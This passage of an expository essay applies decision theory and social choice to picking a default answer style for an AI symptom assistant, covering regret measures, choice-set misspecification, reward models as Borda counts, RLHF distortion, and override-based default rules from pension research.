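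Herman Chernoff raised the general objection in 1954 and considered the problem a serious defect of minimax regret. In *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) replies that consistency across hypothetical menus isn't a virtue in itself, and that breaking the axiom matters only if it harms someone in the actual choice. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option on the menu is at least as good in every state and better in some. Manski also cites Amartya Sen's view that axioms of this kind can't settle the matter independently of context.

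This reply works better for Manski's problem than for defaults. His planner chooses from a menu fixed in advance, while the designer of a default usually draws up the menu. Avoiding options that are worse for some people and better for nobody is also a weak requirement, since A, B, C and D all meet it.

A better defence is that lost opportunities are relevant. If the designer could have supplied D, group 3 loses 7 points under B, and a calculation without D omits that loss. But, as with maximin, this is mainly a reason to supply D to group 3, because moving from C to B still gives each member only one more point. To justify the switch to B, a defender of minimax regret has to hold that a point matters more to someone who is further from their best option. That view is coherent, but it makes the choice of menu a moral question, which the designer should settle before seeing which default each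 menu leads to.

### Four menus

Regret could be measured against at least four different menus of alternatives. Suppose the designer could build D but won't pay for the translation. The settings page is only in English, so members of group 3 can't use it. They know about A and C from other people's screens, but not about B or D. If C is the default, what group 3 is missing is different for each menu.

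| Menu | Options on it for group 3 | Value of the best | Group 3's regret under C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is technically possible | A, B, C, D | 10 | 8 |
| What the designer is willing to offer | A, B, C | 3 | 1 |
| What the user could reach by overriding | C | 2 | 0 |
| What the user knows of | A, C | 2 | 0 |

The known menu is useful for predicting complaints, and the reachable menu shows what a user could gain by acting today. Neither is suitable for choosing a default, because a designer could reduce measured regret by making users worse off. Removing the settings page would leave every user with only the default on their reachable menu, and everyone's regret would fall to zero. Hiding the alternatives from users would have much the same effect on regret measured against the known menu. The reachable menu can also change with the default, so the default with the lowest average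 regret may not have the highest average value.

The technical menu has the opposite fault, since it has no clear limit. An answer written for each user by their own doctor is technically possible, and every default looks poor by comparison. The designer would learn from much of this regret what better product to build, but little about which of the available answers should come first.

The remaining candidate is the set of options the designer is willing to offer. This set suits the decision because the default will come from it, but there must be a limit on what the designer can exclude. In the argument from complaints, users compare the default with an alternative the designer could have chosen, and the designer can't answer that complaint by declining to consider the alternative. So the designer should exclude an option only for a reason they could give to the people who would have liked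 it.

### Three hard cases

Some users might like the assistant to coach them on what to tell a doctor to get antibiotics they don't need. This harms other people, because unnecessary use breeds resistant bacteria. Coaching is technically possible, many users can imagine it, and some may be able to get it by rewording their question, so it could appear on three of the four menus. If group 1 valued it at 12 and nobody else valued it at all, it would have the same effect as option E, changing the minimax regret choice from C to A. User regret counts only the value to the user, so the formula doesn't correct for the harm to others. The designer has to keep such options off the menu, and can give that harm as the reason.

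Cost is a weaker reason to leave D off the menu. With A as the default, giving D to group 3 alone would raise average value by 1.8 points per user, so a designer who cares about the average should leave D out only if it costs more than that on the same scale. Removing D as too expensive also cuts group 3's regret under C abruptly, from 8 to 1. A less drastic method keeps D on the menu but subtracts its cost from its value. If supplying D costs 3 points for each member of group 3, its net value is 7, and minimax regret selects C again. But this method disadvantages minorities, because much of the cost of adding a language is fixed, so a smaller group has a higher cost per member and therefore a smaller measured regret. Costs also fall over time, so a menu that sensibly left out D when translation needed a team of people may be out of date once software can do most of the work.

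The third case is an option that a user would want only after trying it. Suppose group 1 now values the full explanation at 6 but would value it at 12 after using it for two weeks. Choosing between menus doesn't help, because C is already on offer and group 1 knows that it exists but not how much it is worth to them. With the later value, and without D on the menu, average regret is 2.9 under A and 0.2 under C, so the choice changes even under the average rule.

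Whether to use the earlier or the later value depends on why the value changed. If two weeks of explanations teach people what explanations are good for, the later value is better informed. But if people just get used to whatever they have, two weeks of short answers would also raise the value of short answers, and the later values would favour any default that had been in place long enough. A designer could check by having some members of group 1 try each option for the same length of time, which is one use for experiments that show people new alternatives.

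### Learning preferences from the wrong menu

Designers often infer what users want from their choices, so they need to know which options the users were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a robot watching someone shop for peanuts. The shop has two packets, but she notices only the one with flashy packaging, a higher price and fewer peanuts, and buys it. If the robot assumes that she saw both, it will conclude that she likes those features.

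*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) has a similar example, in which the person knows what she wants but can't demonstrate it. She uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, and even her best attempt spills some. If the robot assumes she could have made any movement, it learns to spill coffee.

The same mistake can make the designer overlook a group of users. Suppose the assistant asks new users to pick a style of answer from A, B and C. Everyone picks the option they like best among those they notice, but members of group 3 notice only A and C. They value these at 1 and 2, so they pick C. The designer knows what each group values but not which group a user belongs to, and assumes that everyone considered all three options. Only group 2 would then pick C, so the designer concludes that any user who picks C belongs to group 2 and has no regret. If the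 designer knew that the user had considered only A and C, the user could belong to either group 2 or group 3, with a 40% chance of group 3 given the sizes of the groups.

Across the whole population, half the users pick A and half pick C. The designer infers that groups 1 and 2 each make up half the population and that group 3 doesn't exist. On those figures, the average value is 6.5 for C and 6 for A, so the designer makes C the default. The true averages are 5.5 for C and 5.8 for A. A mistake about the menu users had in mind can therefore lead the designer to the wrong default, even though the menu used to calculate average regret doesn't affect which default minimises it.

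Real people don't always pick their favourite. Both papers therefore use a model in which better options are more likely choices but not certain ones. The probability that a user picks option *c* from menu M is

exp(β u(c)) / Σ over a in M of exp(β u(a))

where u is the user's value for an option and β measures how reliably the user picks better options over worse ones. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the user always picks the best. With β = 1, a user who picks C has a 32% chance of belonging to group 3 if the designer uses the correct menu of A and C, and a 14% chance if the designer wrongly includes B. Allowing for slips makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

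Freedman and colleagues simulated robots learning from people's routes across a grid with patches of lava. They made the robots assume the wrong set of possible routes in five ways, with 24 trials of each, and measured how much worse a robot performed than it would have with the right set. They also call this loss regret. The median loss was zero for all five kinds of error, so a wrong assumption often did no harm. When the assumed set contained every route the person could take, plus a better one that she couldn't, the average loss was 0.23. The designer makes this kind of mistake about group 3.

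One kind of error was far worse, with an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. Here too, the robot's list of the person's options included a better route that she didn't have, but it also left out some of the routes she did have. In one example, she had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad route and included shorter routes with less lava that weren't available to her. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot inferred that she preferred long routes through lava.

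Since the worst results came from overlooking routes, Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options, but Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming few. They prove that if people always choose the best option available to them, a robot that assumes too many options may become certain of the wrong preferences, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. For example, if the assistant's designer assumed that a user had noticed only C, her choice of C would reveal nothing about her, and the chance that she belonged to group 3 would stay at 20%.

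The two papers' results on confidence also differ. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a robot that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident if the best option was among them, the reverse of what the proof implies. This may be because the proof depends on people choosing perfectly, whereas the simulated robots allowed for mistakes. Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their approach on ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. Their robot compared each demonstration with similar or simpler movements, and it learned what the students wanted better than a second robot that assumed any movement was possible. But the students couldn't demonstrate the tasks properly, so the second robot was bound to do badly.

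Waiting for users to reveal which options they have isn't practical, because people seldom choose options they dislike. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone who has one good and one bad option, and who chooses fairly reliably, has at most a 29% chance of choosing the bad one at least once in 50 attempts. Likewise, a log of users' settings doesn't distinguish an option that a user rejected from one that the user never noticed.

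A designer who is unsure of the menu can assign probabilities to the large and small menus instead of assuming one of them. Suppose that everyone has noticed A and C, and that each user has an even chance of having noticed B, whichever group they belong to. Everyone in group 2, which is 30% of users, picks C. Members of group 3 pick C only if they missed B, which adds another 10% of users. A user who picks C then has a 25% chance of belonging to group 3, compared with 0% if the designer assumes that everyone noticed B and 40% if that nobody did.

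## Comparing the regret of different users

In the averages so far, a point of regret is equally bad for every user because the invented numbers put everyone on one scale. A designer with real users has to find such a scale or choose a default without one.

### Why regrets need a common scale

Economists often measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another by offering them gambles. Suppose a member of group 1 finds option C exactly as good as a lottery with a one-in-three chance of A and a two-in-three chance of B. C is then a third of the way from B to A, which fits the values in the table (4 for B, 6 for C and 10 for A). But 40 for B, 60 for C and 100 for A would fit just as well. Her choices show that she loses one and a half times as much under B as under C, but not how either loss compares with someone else's.

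The choice of default depends on that missing information. With the original numbers, A has the lowest average regret. If we halve group 1's values, C has the lowest, at 1.2 against 1.9 for A. If we instead multiply group 3's values by 20, B has the lowest, at 3.9 against 6 for C and 9.5 for A. Neither change would affect what members of the group would choose.

If we can rescale each user's values at will, we can still tell which users have no regret and reject an option that is worse for everybody, but we can do little else. Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this result still holds when we know how strongly each person holds their preferences, as long as we can't compare that strength between people.

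Multiplying users' values instead of adding them partly avoids the difficulty. Doubling one user's values doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. In the example, the geometric mean, weighted by group size, is 5.0 for C, 3.9 for A and 3.8 for B. But adding a constant to one user's values can change this ranking, so the designer still has to decide what counts as zero for each user.

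In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that we compare people all the time, by imagining ourselves in their position. Rough comparisons may be enough. In the example, B wins only if a point is worth more than 9.5 times as much to group 3 as to the others, so a designer can rule out B with some confidence. The choice between A and C is much more sensitive to these comparisons, because C wins if a point is worth less than 85% as much to group 1 as to everyone else.

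Other measures of regret are meant to avoid such judgements. The table gives the average regret under three of them, with the largest regret of any group in brackets.

| Measure of regret | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 1.9 (5) | 3.9 (6) | 2.2 (4) |
| Share of the user's best value | 0.35 (0.71) | 0.43 (0.60) | 0.27 (0.40) |
| Share of the user's range of values | 0.50 (1) | 0.68 (1) | 0.43 (0.67) |
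| Number of options the user likes better | 1.0 (2) | 1.3 (2) | 0.7 (1) |

### Regret as a share of the best option

The regret ratio is user regret divided by the value of that user's best option:

r_i(d) / max over a in M of u_i(a)

Multiplying all of a user's values by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. Zeighami and Wong, in *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database*, use it for problems such as choosing which hotels a booking site should show to anonymous visitors. A visitor's regret is the value of her favourite hotel in the whole database minus the value of her favourite on the page. If the page has room for only one hotel, that hotel is in effect a default. (Algorithms for filling longer pages belong with the question of offering several defaults.)

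The average regret ratio picks C where average regret picked A, because dividing by each user's best value changes the weight of a point. A point now counts for 1/10 in group 1, 1/7 in group 2 and 1/3 in group 3. If the original points were comparable between users, the ratio gives the most weight per point to the people with the least to gain. Some designers may want that, but they would then be making a moral choice rather than correcting a measurement error.

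The ratio also needs a meaningful zero. *Rank-Regret Minimization* (2021) criticises it because adding the same constant to all values changes the ratios. Adding 20 to every value in the example leaves each group's regret unchanged, but A now has the lowest average ratio, at 0.073 against 0.075 for C. As the constant grows, everyone's best value becomes nearly the same in relative terms, and the rule turns into ordinary average regret. A designer who uses the ratio therefore has to decide what counts as zero value. Choosing no answer may lead to a different default than choosing the most useless answer imaginable.

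Even when ratios are averaged, the choice of default also depends on which other options are on the menu. Suppose the designer adds an option worth 20 to group 2 and nothing to the other groups. The average ratio becomes 0.40 for A and 0.46 for C, so A becomes the default, although group 2 much prefers C. Group 2's best option is now worth more, so each point the group gains or loses counts for less. Minimax regret had the opposite effect in the earlier example with D, where adding a better option for group 3 led to a default that group 3 liked more.

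Zeighami and Wong prefer the average ratio to the largest one because the largest doesn't depend on how common each kind of user is. To test this, they used three methods to choose sets of five from 664 basketball players, based on the players' statistics. Of 702 people who knew some basketball, 56% thought the set with the lowest average ratio had the best players, and 17% chose the set designed for the lowest maximum ratio. The other 27% chose a set built to include as many users' favourites as possible, which differed from the first set by one player. This is modest support for averaging, but people were asked which players were better, so the result provides little evidence about whether the average treats people with unusual tastes fairly.

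### Rescaling everyone from 0 to 1

A second repair gives each user's worst option a value of 0 and their best a value of 1:

v_i(a) = (u_i(a) − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i)

A user's regret is then their original regret divided by the difference in value between their best and worst options. Adding a constant to all of a user's values, or multiplying them by a positive constant, no longer changes the result. If every user's worst option is worth 0, the result equals the regret ratio.

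Choosing the option with the highest sum of these values is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, for people with preferences over lotteries. Yves Sprumont's *On Relative Egalitarianism* (2013) gives a similar derivation for a rule that applies leximin to the rescaled values, comparing options by their worst-off user first. Since rescaling makes everyone's best option worth 1, minimax regret and maximin agree. All of these rules pick C in the example.

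The method's main weakness is that its choice depends on options nobody wants. Suppose the designer adds option F, worth 5 to group 1, 0 to group 2 and 2 to group 3. F is no better than C for anyone and worse for most people. But it is group 2's new worst option, so that group's range grows from 5 points to 7 and its rescaled regret under A falls from 1 to 0.71. A now has the lowest average regret, at 0.41 against 0.43 for C. Adding F would not change the minimax regret choice on the original scale, because F is nobody's favourite. Dhillon and Mertens require independence only for options that everyone finds equal in value to some lottery over the others. This condition doesn't cover F, because no lottery over A, B and C is as bad for group 2.

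A designer can prevent this by fixing the best and worst reference points before drawing up the shortlist. Rescaling still assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake, so someone who barely notices the difference between answers gets as much influence as someone who could miss an urgent warning. A designer can defend this as a kind of equal vote, and it stops the user who valued B at 50 from dominating the average. Rescaling works less well for comparing defaults by their worst case, because in a large and varied population nearly every option will be somebody's worst, and the largest rescaled regret will therefore be 1 for nearly every default.

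### Money and time

Money offers a scale that people already share. The designer could ask what each user would pay to swap the default for their favourite option. For small sums, the answer is roughly

r_i(d) / λ_i

where λ_i is the value to user *i* of one more pound. The trouble is that an extra pound usually matters less to a rich person, so the same loss looks larger in money when a rich person bears it. Suppose a pound is worth 1 point to groups 1 and 3, but half a point to group 2 because its members are richer. Group 2's regret under A is then £10 instead of £5. Average regret rises to £3.40 for A and stays at £2.20 for C, so C wins because group 2 has more money.

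A designer can ask what a user would pay to get their favourite option instead of the default, or what payment would make them accept the default. The second question can produce a higher figure, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. To choose between the two questions, the designer has to decide whether users are entitled to their favourite option or have to buy it.

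If regret is measured in time, λ_i is the value of a minute to user i. Regret then seems smallest for the busiest people, even though time looks fairer than money because everyone has the same number of minutes in a day. A parent with two jobs may refuse to spend five minutes on a better answer that a retired person would gladly wait for, even if the answer would help the parent more. Adjusting for income or free time would help, but the designer would need to know how much a pound or a minute is worth to different people, which is the original problem.

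### Counting better options

One measure, rank-regret, avoids numerical values by counting the options on the menu that a user likes better than the default. Under A, members of groups 2 and 3 each like two other options better, so the average rank-regret is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0. It is 1.3 for B and 0.7 for C. The designer needs to know only how each user orders the options, so adding a constant to a user's values or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect.

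The option with the lowest average rank-regret also wins under a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the number of other options it beats in a voter's ranking, averaged here over users. With three options, each user's Borda count and rank-regret for an option add up to 2, so the average Borda counts are 1.0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.3 for C.

A trivial preference counts as much as a vital one in a ranking, so adding near-copies of an option can easily distort the result. Suppose the designer adds A2, a version of A with slightly clumsier wording, and everyone ranks it just below A. A now beats one more option in every user's ranking, while C beats one more only in the rankings of groups 2 and 3. The Borda counts become 2.0 for A and 1.8 for C, so A wins.

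Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when a language model generates the candidate answers, many will be near-copies that paraphrase each other. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers similar to many others. Its guarantee assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random, so it doesn't cover a case like A2, where everyone reliably prefers the original. The designer also has to decide how to measure similarity between answers.

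### What a reward model computes

The Borda count is also used without anyone deliberately choosing it. Developers of AI assistants often show people two answers and ask which is better. They use the results to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score meant to predict these choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when the people have different preferences, the scores rank answers by their Borda count.

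The usual reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the choice formula from the previous section with a menu of two answers, scores in place of values and β set to 1. If data is unlimited and every pair is equally common, the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their actual average win rate, which is the Borda count divided by the number of rival answers.

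In the example, half of users prefer A to B, half prefer A to C, and 80% prefer C to B. The average win rates are 50% for A, 35% for B and 65% for C. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, −0.42 for B and 0.42 for C. The model therefore predicts that 60% of users prefer C to A, although only half do. No set of scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, so the model matches C's average win rate but overstates its win rate against A.

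Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring answers acceptable to many people over those with intense but narrow support. This can produce a good compromise or a bland answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not see information about a grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but a few may not find out how to pay for college. A reward model trained only on who preferred which answer can't detect this imbalance.

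The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give every answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score all answers, so improving one prediction can make another worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model, unlike Borda, can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

### How much welfare rankings can hide

Researchers use distortion to measure how badly a default chosen from users' rankings could turn out. For each set of user values consistent with the rankings, they divide the average value of the best option by that of the chosen one. Distortion is the highest of these ratios. A distortion of 1 means the chosen option is certainly the best, and a distortion of 3 means another option could be three times as good.

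Without a limit on the values, the ratio can be infinite. A common limit requires each user's values to add up to 1, which is another form of rescaling. Here are the results for the rankings in the example.

| Default | Borda count | Distortion | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| B: plain-language answer | 0.7 | 9.25 | 0.55 |
| C: full explanation | 1.3 | 6 | 0.50 |

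The worst case for C is that group 1 values only A, group 3 values only B, and group 2 values all three equally. Then C is worth 0.1 on average and A is worth 0.6. A is safer because half the users rank it first, and a first choice among three options must be worth at least a third of the total. But A is the better choice only if the designer plans for the worst case. When we rescale the example's actual values to add up to 1, C is worth 0.38 on average and A is worth 0.33.

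The last column uses subtraction instead of division. In *Subset Selection via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (2017), Caragiannis, Nath, Procaccia and Shah call this measure regret. It is the designer's worst-case regret, measured in average value. In their experiments, rules based on this difference gave more convincing results than rules based on the ratio. The ratio can become enormous when the chosen option is worth almost nothing, even if no option is worth much more.

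The best rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion that grows in proportion to m², where *m* is the number of options, according to Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Choosing the option with the most first-place rankings achieves this. The Borda rule's distortion is infinite, because it can pick an option that nobody ranks first, and such an option might be worth nothing to anyone. Gölz and colleagues consider this comparison a sign that the framework is too pessimistic, since few voting theorists would recommend counting only first choices.

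### What inconsistent choices reveal

Gölz and colleagues get better results by assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, each user's values lie between 0 and 1, and each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their values multiplied by β, where a higher β again means more reliable choices. Someone with a slight preference often picks the other option by mistake, while someone with a strong preference rarely does, so the percentages contain some information about how strong preferences are.

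To apply this to the example, we can divide all its values by 10 and work out how often each option would beat the other two on average.

| Average win rate | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many mistakes (β = 2) | 55% | 42% | 53% |
| Few mistakes (β = 10) | 55% | 33% | 62% |
| No mistakes | 50% | 35% | 65% |

When users make many mistakes, the Borda rule picks A, which has the highest average value. When they make few, it picks C.

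The information is incomplete because win rates rise steeply for small differences in value and level off for large ones. Gölz and colleagues construct a case that exploits this. With β = 10, suppose just under 5% of users value one option at 1 and the rest at 0, and everyone else values that option at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out 50–50, although the minority's favourite is worth about five times as much on average as any other option. If each user answers only one question, no method can tell which option that is. No method can therefore guarantee a distortion below

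(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. This is 1.3 for β = 2 and 5 for β = 10.

One training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no other answer or mix beats in direct comparisons, rather than scoring each answer. In the example, it picks A at both levels of β, because A beats B and narrowly beats C. The Borda rule has a weaker guarantee, that its distortion is at most the square of the limit. In the example, it loses little even when it picks C, because A is only 1.05 times as good on average.

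The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the assistant to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Developers normally also restrict how far this training can move the assistant from its earlier behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that with this restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer *c* that the restriction prevents the assistant from giving often. The scores of the other two answers, *a* and *b*, therefore depend mostly on how often users prefer them to *c*. A tiny minority who love *b* can raise its score above that of *a*, even though *a* is worth far more to users on average.

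In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the assistant tends to give. They show that without the mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. So disagreement among users isn't enough on its own to make RLHF fail badly, and developers have a reason to collect comparisons of answers that the assistant would give.

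Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a method like Nash learning loses little average value when some single option would leave users with little average regret. Apart from sampling error, the loss is at most the lowest achievable average regret multiplied by one less than the distortion limit above. In the example, the lowest average regret is 1.9 points. For β = 2, this guarantees an average value of 5.2 points out of a possible 5.8, compared with 4.4 under the general limit. For β = 10, the new guarantee is useless because the loss it allows exceeds 5.8.

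Brodkey and colleagues also train an assistant that can treat overlapping groups differently, with a guarantee for every group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that did worst, the best single coffee was 1.08 times as good as what the group got, compared with 1.28 times under ordinary Nash learning. The calculation treats a rating point as worth the same to every taster.

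The theory makes a similar assumption by giving everyone the same β. Someone whose values were half as large and whose β was twice as large would make the same choices, so the method can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. If older users read both answers before choosing and younger users skim them, the method will treat the older users as having more at stake.

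## Defaults that users can override

The averages and worst cases so far leave out overriding. An informed user who can override loses only the smaller of their regret and the override cost, so their loss under default *d* is

min(r_i(d), k_i)

where k_i is the override cost to user *i*, on the same scale as the values. Suppose it is 3 points for everyone. Under A, each member of group 2 then loses 3 points instead of 5, while members of group 3, whose regret is only 2, keep the default.

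| Loss when overriding costs 3 | Group 1 (50%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (20%) | Average | Users who override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 30% |
| B: plain-language answer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| C: full explanation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 50% |

(Group 2 would neither gain nor lose by overriding B, and the table assumes that it doesn't bother.)

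A still has the lowest average loss. But the largest loss is now 3 under every option, so they tie under minimax regret. They remain tied as long as a user loses no more than 4 points by overriding the default. Above that, minimax regret selects C again, because nobody loses more than 4 points under C. The lexicographic version of the rule breaks the tie in favour of A, because the fewest users lose the full 3 points under A. Maximin still selects B, because switching is never worth losing 3 points for group 3, which remains the worst-off group.

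A designer can also reduce losses by making the default easier to override. If overriding lost a user 1 point instead of 3, the average loss would be 0.5 points for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. Starting from B, this change would reduce the average loss by 1.6 points, whereas switching the default to A without making overriding easier would reduce it by 1.1.

The cap protects only people who know that they can override, weigh the effort correctly and know what they want. (Users who don't know that they can override raise a separate problem of measurement.)

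### Counting overrides

In 2003 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed choosing the default that the fewest people override. With an override cost of 3, this rule picks A, which also has the lowest average loss. The rule is attractive because the designer only has to count overrides. Thaler and Sunstein justified it informally, according to Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, and later economists have tried to establish when it is right.

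The count of overrides leaves out how much people lose when they keep the default. Suppose a user loses 4.5 points by overriding. Nobody now overrides C, while group 2 still overrides A, so the rule picks C, even though the average loss is higher under C (2.2) than under A (1.75). *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) locates the problem by sorting users by whether they would override the old default, the new one, both or neither. When the designer replaces A with C, group 2 stops overriding, and the count reflects that improvement. Group 1 keeps the default in both cases, so the count does not reflect the 4 points it loses from the change.

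Choosing the default with the fewest overrides also goes wrong if some people override readily and others never do. Suppose members of group 1 always choose their own setting and lose nothing by doing so, while nobody else ever changes the default. Nobody overrides A, because group 1 already wants it. Under B or C, half of users override. The rule therefore picks A, even though its average loss is the highest, at 1.9 compared with 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. The designer should ignore group 1 here and choose for the people who will keep the default.

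Some real populations may be like this. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell cite research on US Medicare drug plans, where override rates may hardly respond to the default. One explanation they give is that some people always override and others never do. In many other settings, people behave as though overriding is equally inconvenient however far the default is from what they want. Fewer people choose an option when the default is close to it than when the default is far away, because a small difference isn't worth correcting. Goldin and Reck find this pattern in studies of pension contributions, charitable donations, taxi tips and office thermostats.

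### The weight on a user who stays

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that counting can work much more generally if the designer weights some people more than others. Their main model covers a continuously adjustable setting, such as a pension contribution rate or screen brightness. Each worker has an ideal rate and an override cost, γ, and gives later consequences a weight of β relative to that cost. (This β is unrelated to the one that measured how reliably users choose.) At β = 1 the worker weighs later consequences correctly, and at β = 0.5 the worker counts a future benefit at half its worth. The designer treats any β below 1 as a mistake.

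The derivation has four steps:

1. A worker overrides if β times the regret is at least γ, and so keeps the default if the regret is below γ/β.
2. Close to the ideal, regret grows with the square of the distance, so it is about v(D − x\*)², where D is the default, x\* is the ideal rate and v measures how quickly the loss grows. The workers who stay are those whose ideals lie within some distance t of the default, where vt² = γ/β.
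3. If ideals are spread evenly over that narrow band, the average regret of the workers who stay is the average of vz² for z between −t and t. This is vt²/3, or γ/(3β).
4. If those workers had overridden, each would have lost γ. By staying they save, on average, γ − γ/(3β).

The result doesn't depend on v. A steeper loss makes the band narrower, but the average regret within the band is still a third of the highest. To compare workers, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell replace γ with η, the worker's override cost relative to the population average. The weight on a worker who keeps the default is then

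η(1 − 1/(3β))

and the best default is the one with the largest weighted number of people keeping it. With an override cost of 3 points, the figures are as follows.

| Weight on later consequences (β) | Highest regret a user will accept | Average regret of those who stay | Average saving from staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 4 | −1 |

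At β = 1, staying is a good decision for everyone who stays. As β falls, people tolerate defaults further from their ideals, and their average regret rises. Below β = 1/3, that average exceeds the cost of overriding, so the weight becomes negative and the designer should maximise overrides. The formula therefore yields both results from earlier papers, which found that a designer should minimise overrides under some conditions and maximise them under others.

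The plain count picks the same default as the weighted one if people's ideals, and how fast their losses grow, are unrelated to their override costs and biases. If ideals are unrelated to every other difference between people, and missing one's ideal by a given amount is equally bad wherever the ideal lies, the best default is the most common ideal when β is above a third for everyone, and the rarest when it is below a third for everyone. A designer can learn how common each ideal is by having a trial group make an active choice.

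All this assumes the designer accepts people's ideals. If higher contributions also benefit others, the best default is higher than the most common ideal. If ideals are normally distributed, bias is mild, and the benefit to others is proportional to the contribution, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell place the best default between the 50th and 84th percentiles of ideals, depending on the size of the benefit and the shape of workers' losses.

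### Why short menus are different

The symptom assistant has three options, and for short menus like this the weight is η, regardless of the users' bias β. Suppose that users lose 0.1 points by overriding and have a β of 1/4. They will accept a regret of up to 0.4. The smallest nonzero regret in the example is 1, so everyone whose favourite differs from the default overrides it. The people who stay already have their favourite, so they have no regret and avoid the full 0.1-point loss from overriding. With a continuous setting, there are always some people whose favourite is so close to the default that they stay and lose a little.

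Differences in the burden of overriding still matter. Suppose this burden is 0.3 points for groups 1 and 3 and 0.6 for group 2, whose members find the settings page harder to use. If everyone had to override, the average burden would be 0.39. Making A the default spares group 1 and reduces the average by 0.15, while making C the default spares group 2 and reduces it by 0.18. C is therefore the better default, although more people would keep A.

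Pension plans are somewhere in between. Contribution rates are nearly continuous, but many workers want either to contribute nothing or to contribute exactly enough to get the employer's full matching payment. In such cases the weight becomes η(1 − s/(3β)), where s is the share of those keeping the default who would ideally have something else. (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's verbal definition gives the opposite share, but their derivation requires this one.)

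A designer can estimate s by moving the default. Suppose 10% of workers choose a 6% rate when the default is far away, and 40% end up with 6% when it is the default. Roughly a quarter of that 40% actually want 6%, so s is 0.75. The weight then turns negative at β = 1/4 instead of 1/3, and only a more severe bias justifies driving people away from that default.

### Tests on pension plans

The weighted-count formula is exact only as override costs approach zero, so Bernheim and Mueller Gastell tested it on simulated pension plans with contribution rates from 0 to 5%. When three-quarters of workers overrode the best default, the formula achieved at least 91% of the possible gain over a default of zero in every simulation in their main set. When only 40% overrode it, the formula achieved between 77% and almost 100% of that gain. Both cases are realistic, since a study of an actual plan found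 override rates from about 20% to 75%, depending on how long employees had been at the company.

The rule did worst when workers' ideal rates clustered around 2% and 3% and the default was hard to override. In that case, it set the default between the two rates, where workers from both clusters would accept it. Average welfare was higher with a default near the more common rate, because more of the workers who kept it were close to their ideals.

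Leaving out the weights usually made little difference, except in a simulation with ten groups where workers who wanted higher contributions also had much higher override costs. There, the plain count set the default too low because it gave too much importance to people who could override easily, and it never achieved 95% of the possible gain. The weighted count achieved more than 99% as long as over 51% of workers overrode. None of these simulations used a β below 0.5, so they support minimising overrides under mild bias but don't test the advice to maximise them under severe bias.

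Bernheim had earlier studied pension plans with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2015). In simulations fitted to data on employees' contributions, they found that choosing the default that the fewest employees would override caused only small welfare losses, even when another default was better. The best default was also much the same under several explanations of why employees stick with defaults.

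The default even stayed the same whether or not the low weight on later benefits counted as a mistake. The formula helps explain this. A designer who accepts workers' own weighing would give each worker who stays a weight of two-thirds of η, whatever β is. If β is the same for everyone and above a third, this weight is a constant positive multiple of the corrected one, so both lead to the same default.

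### Making everyone choose

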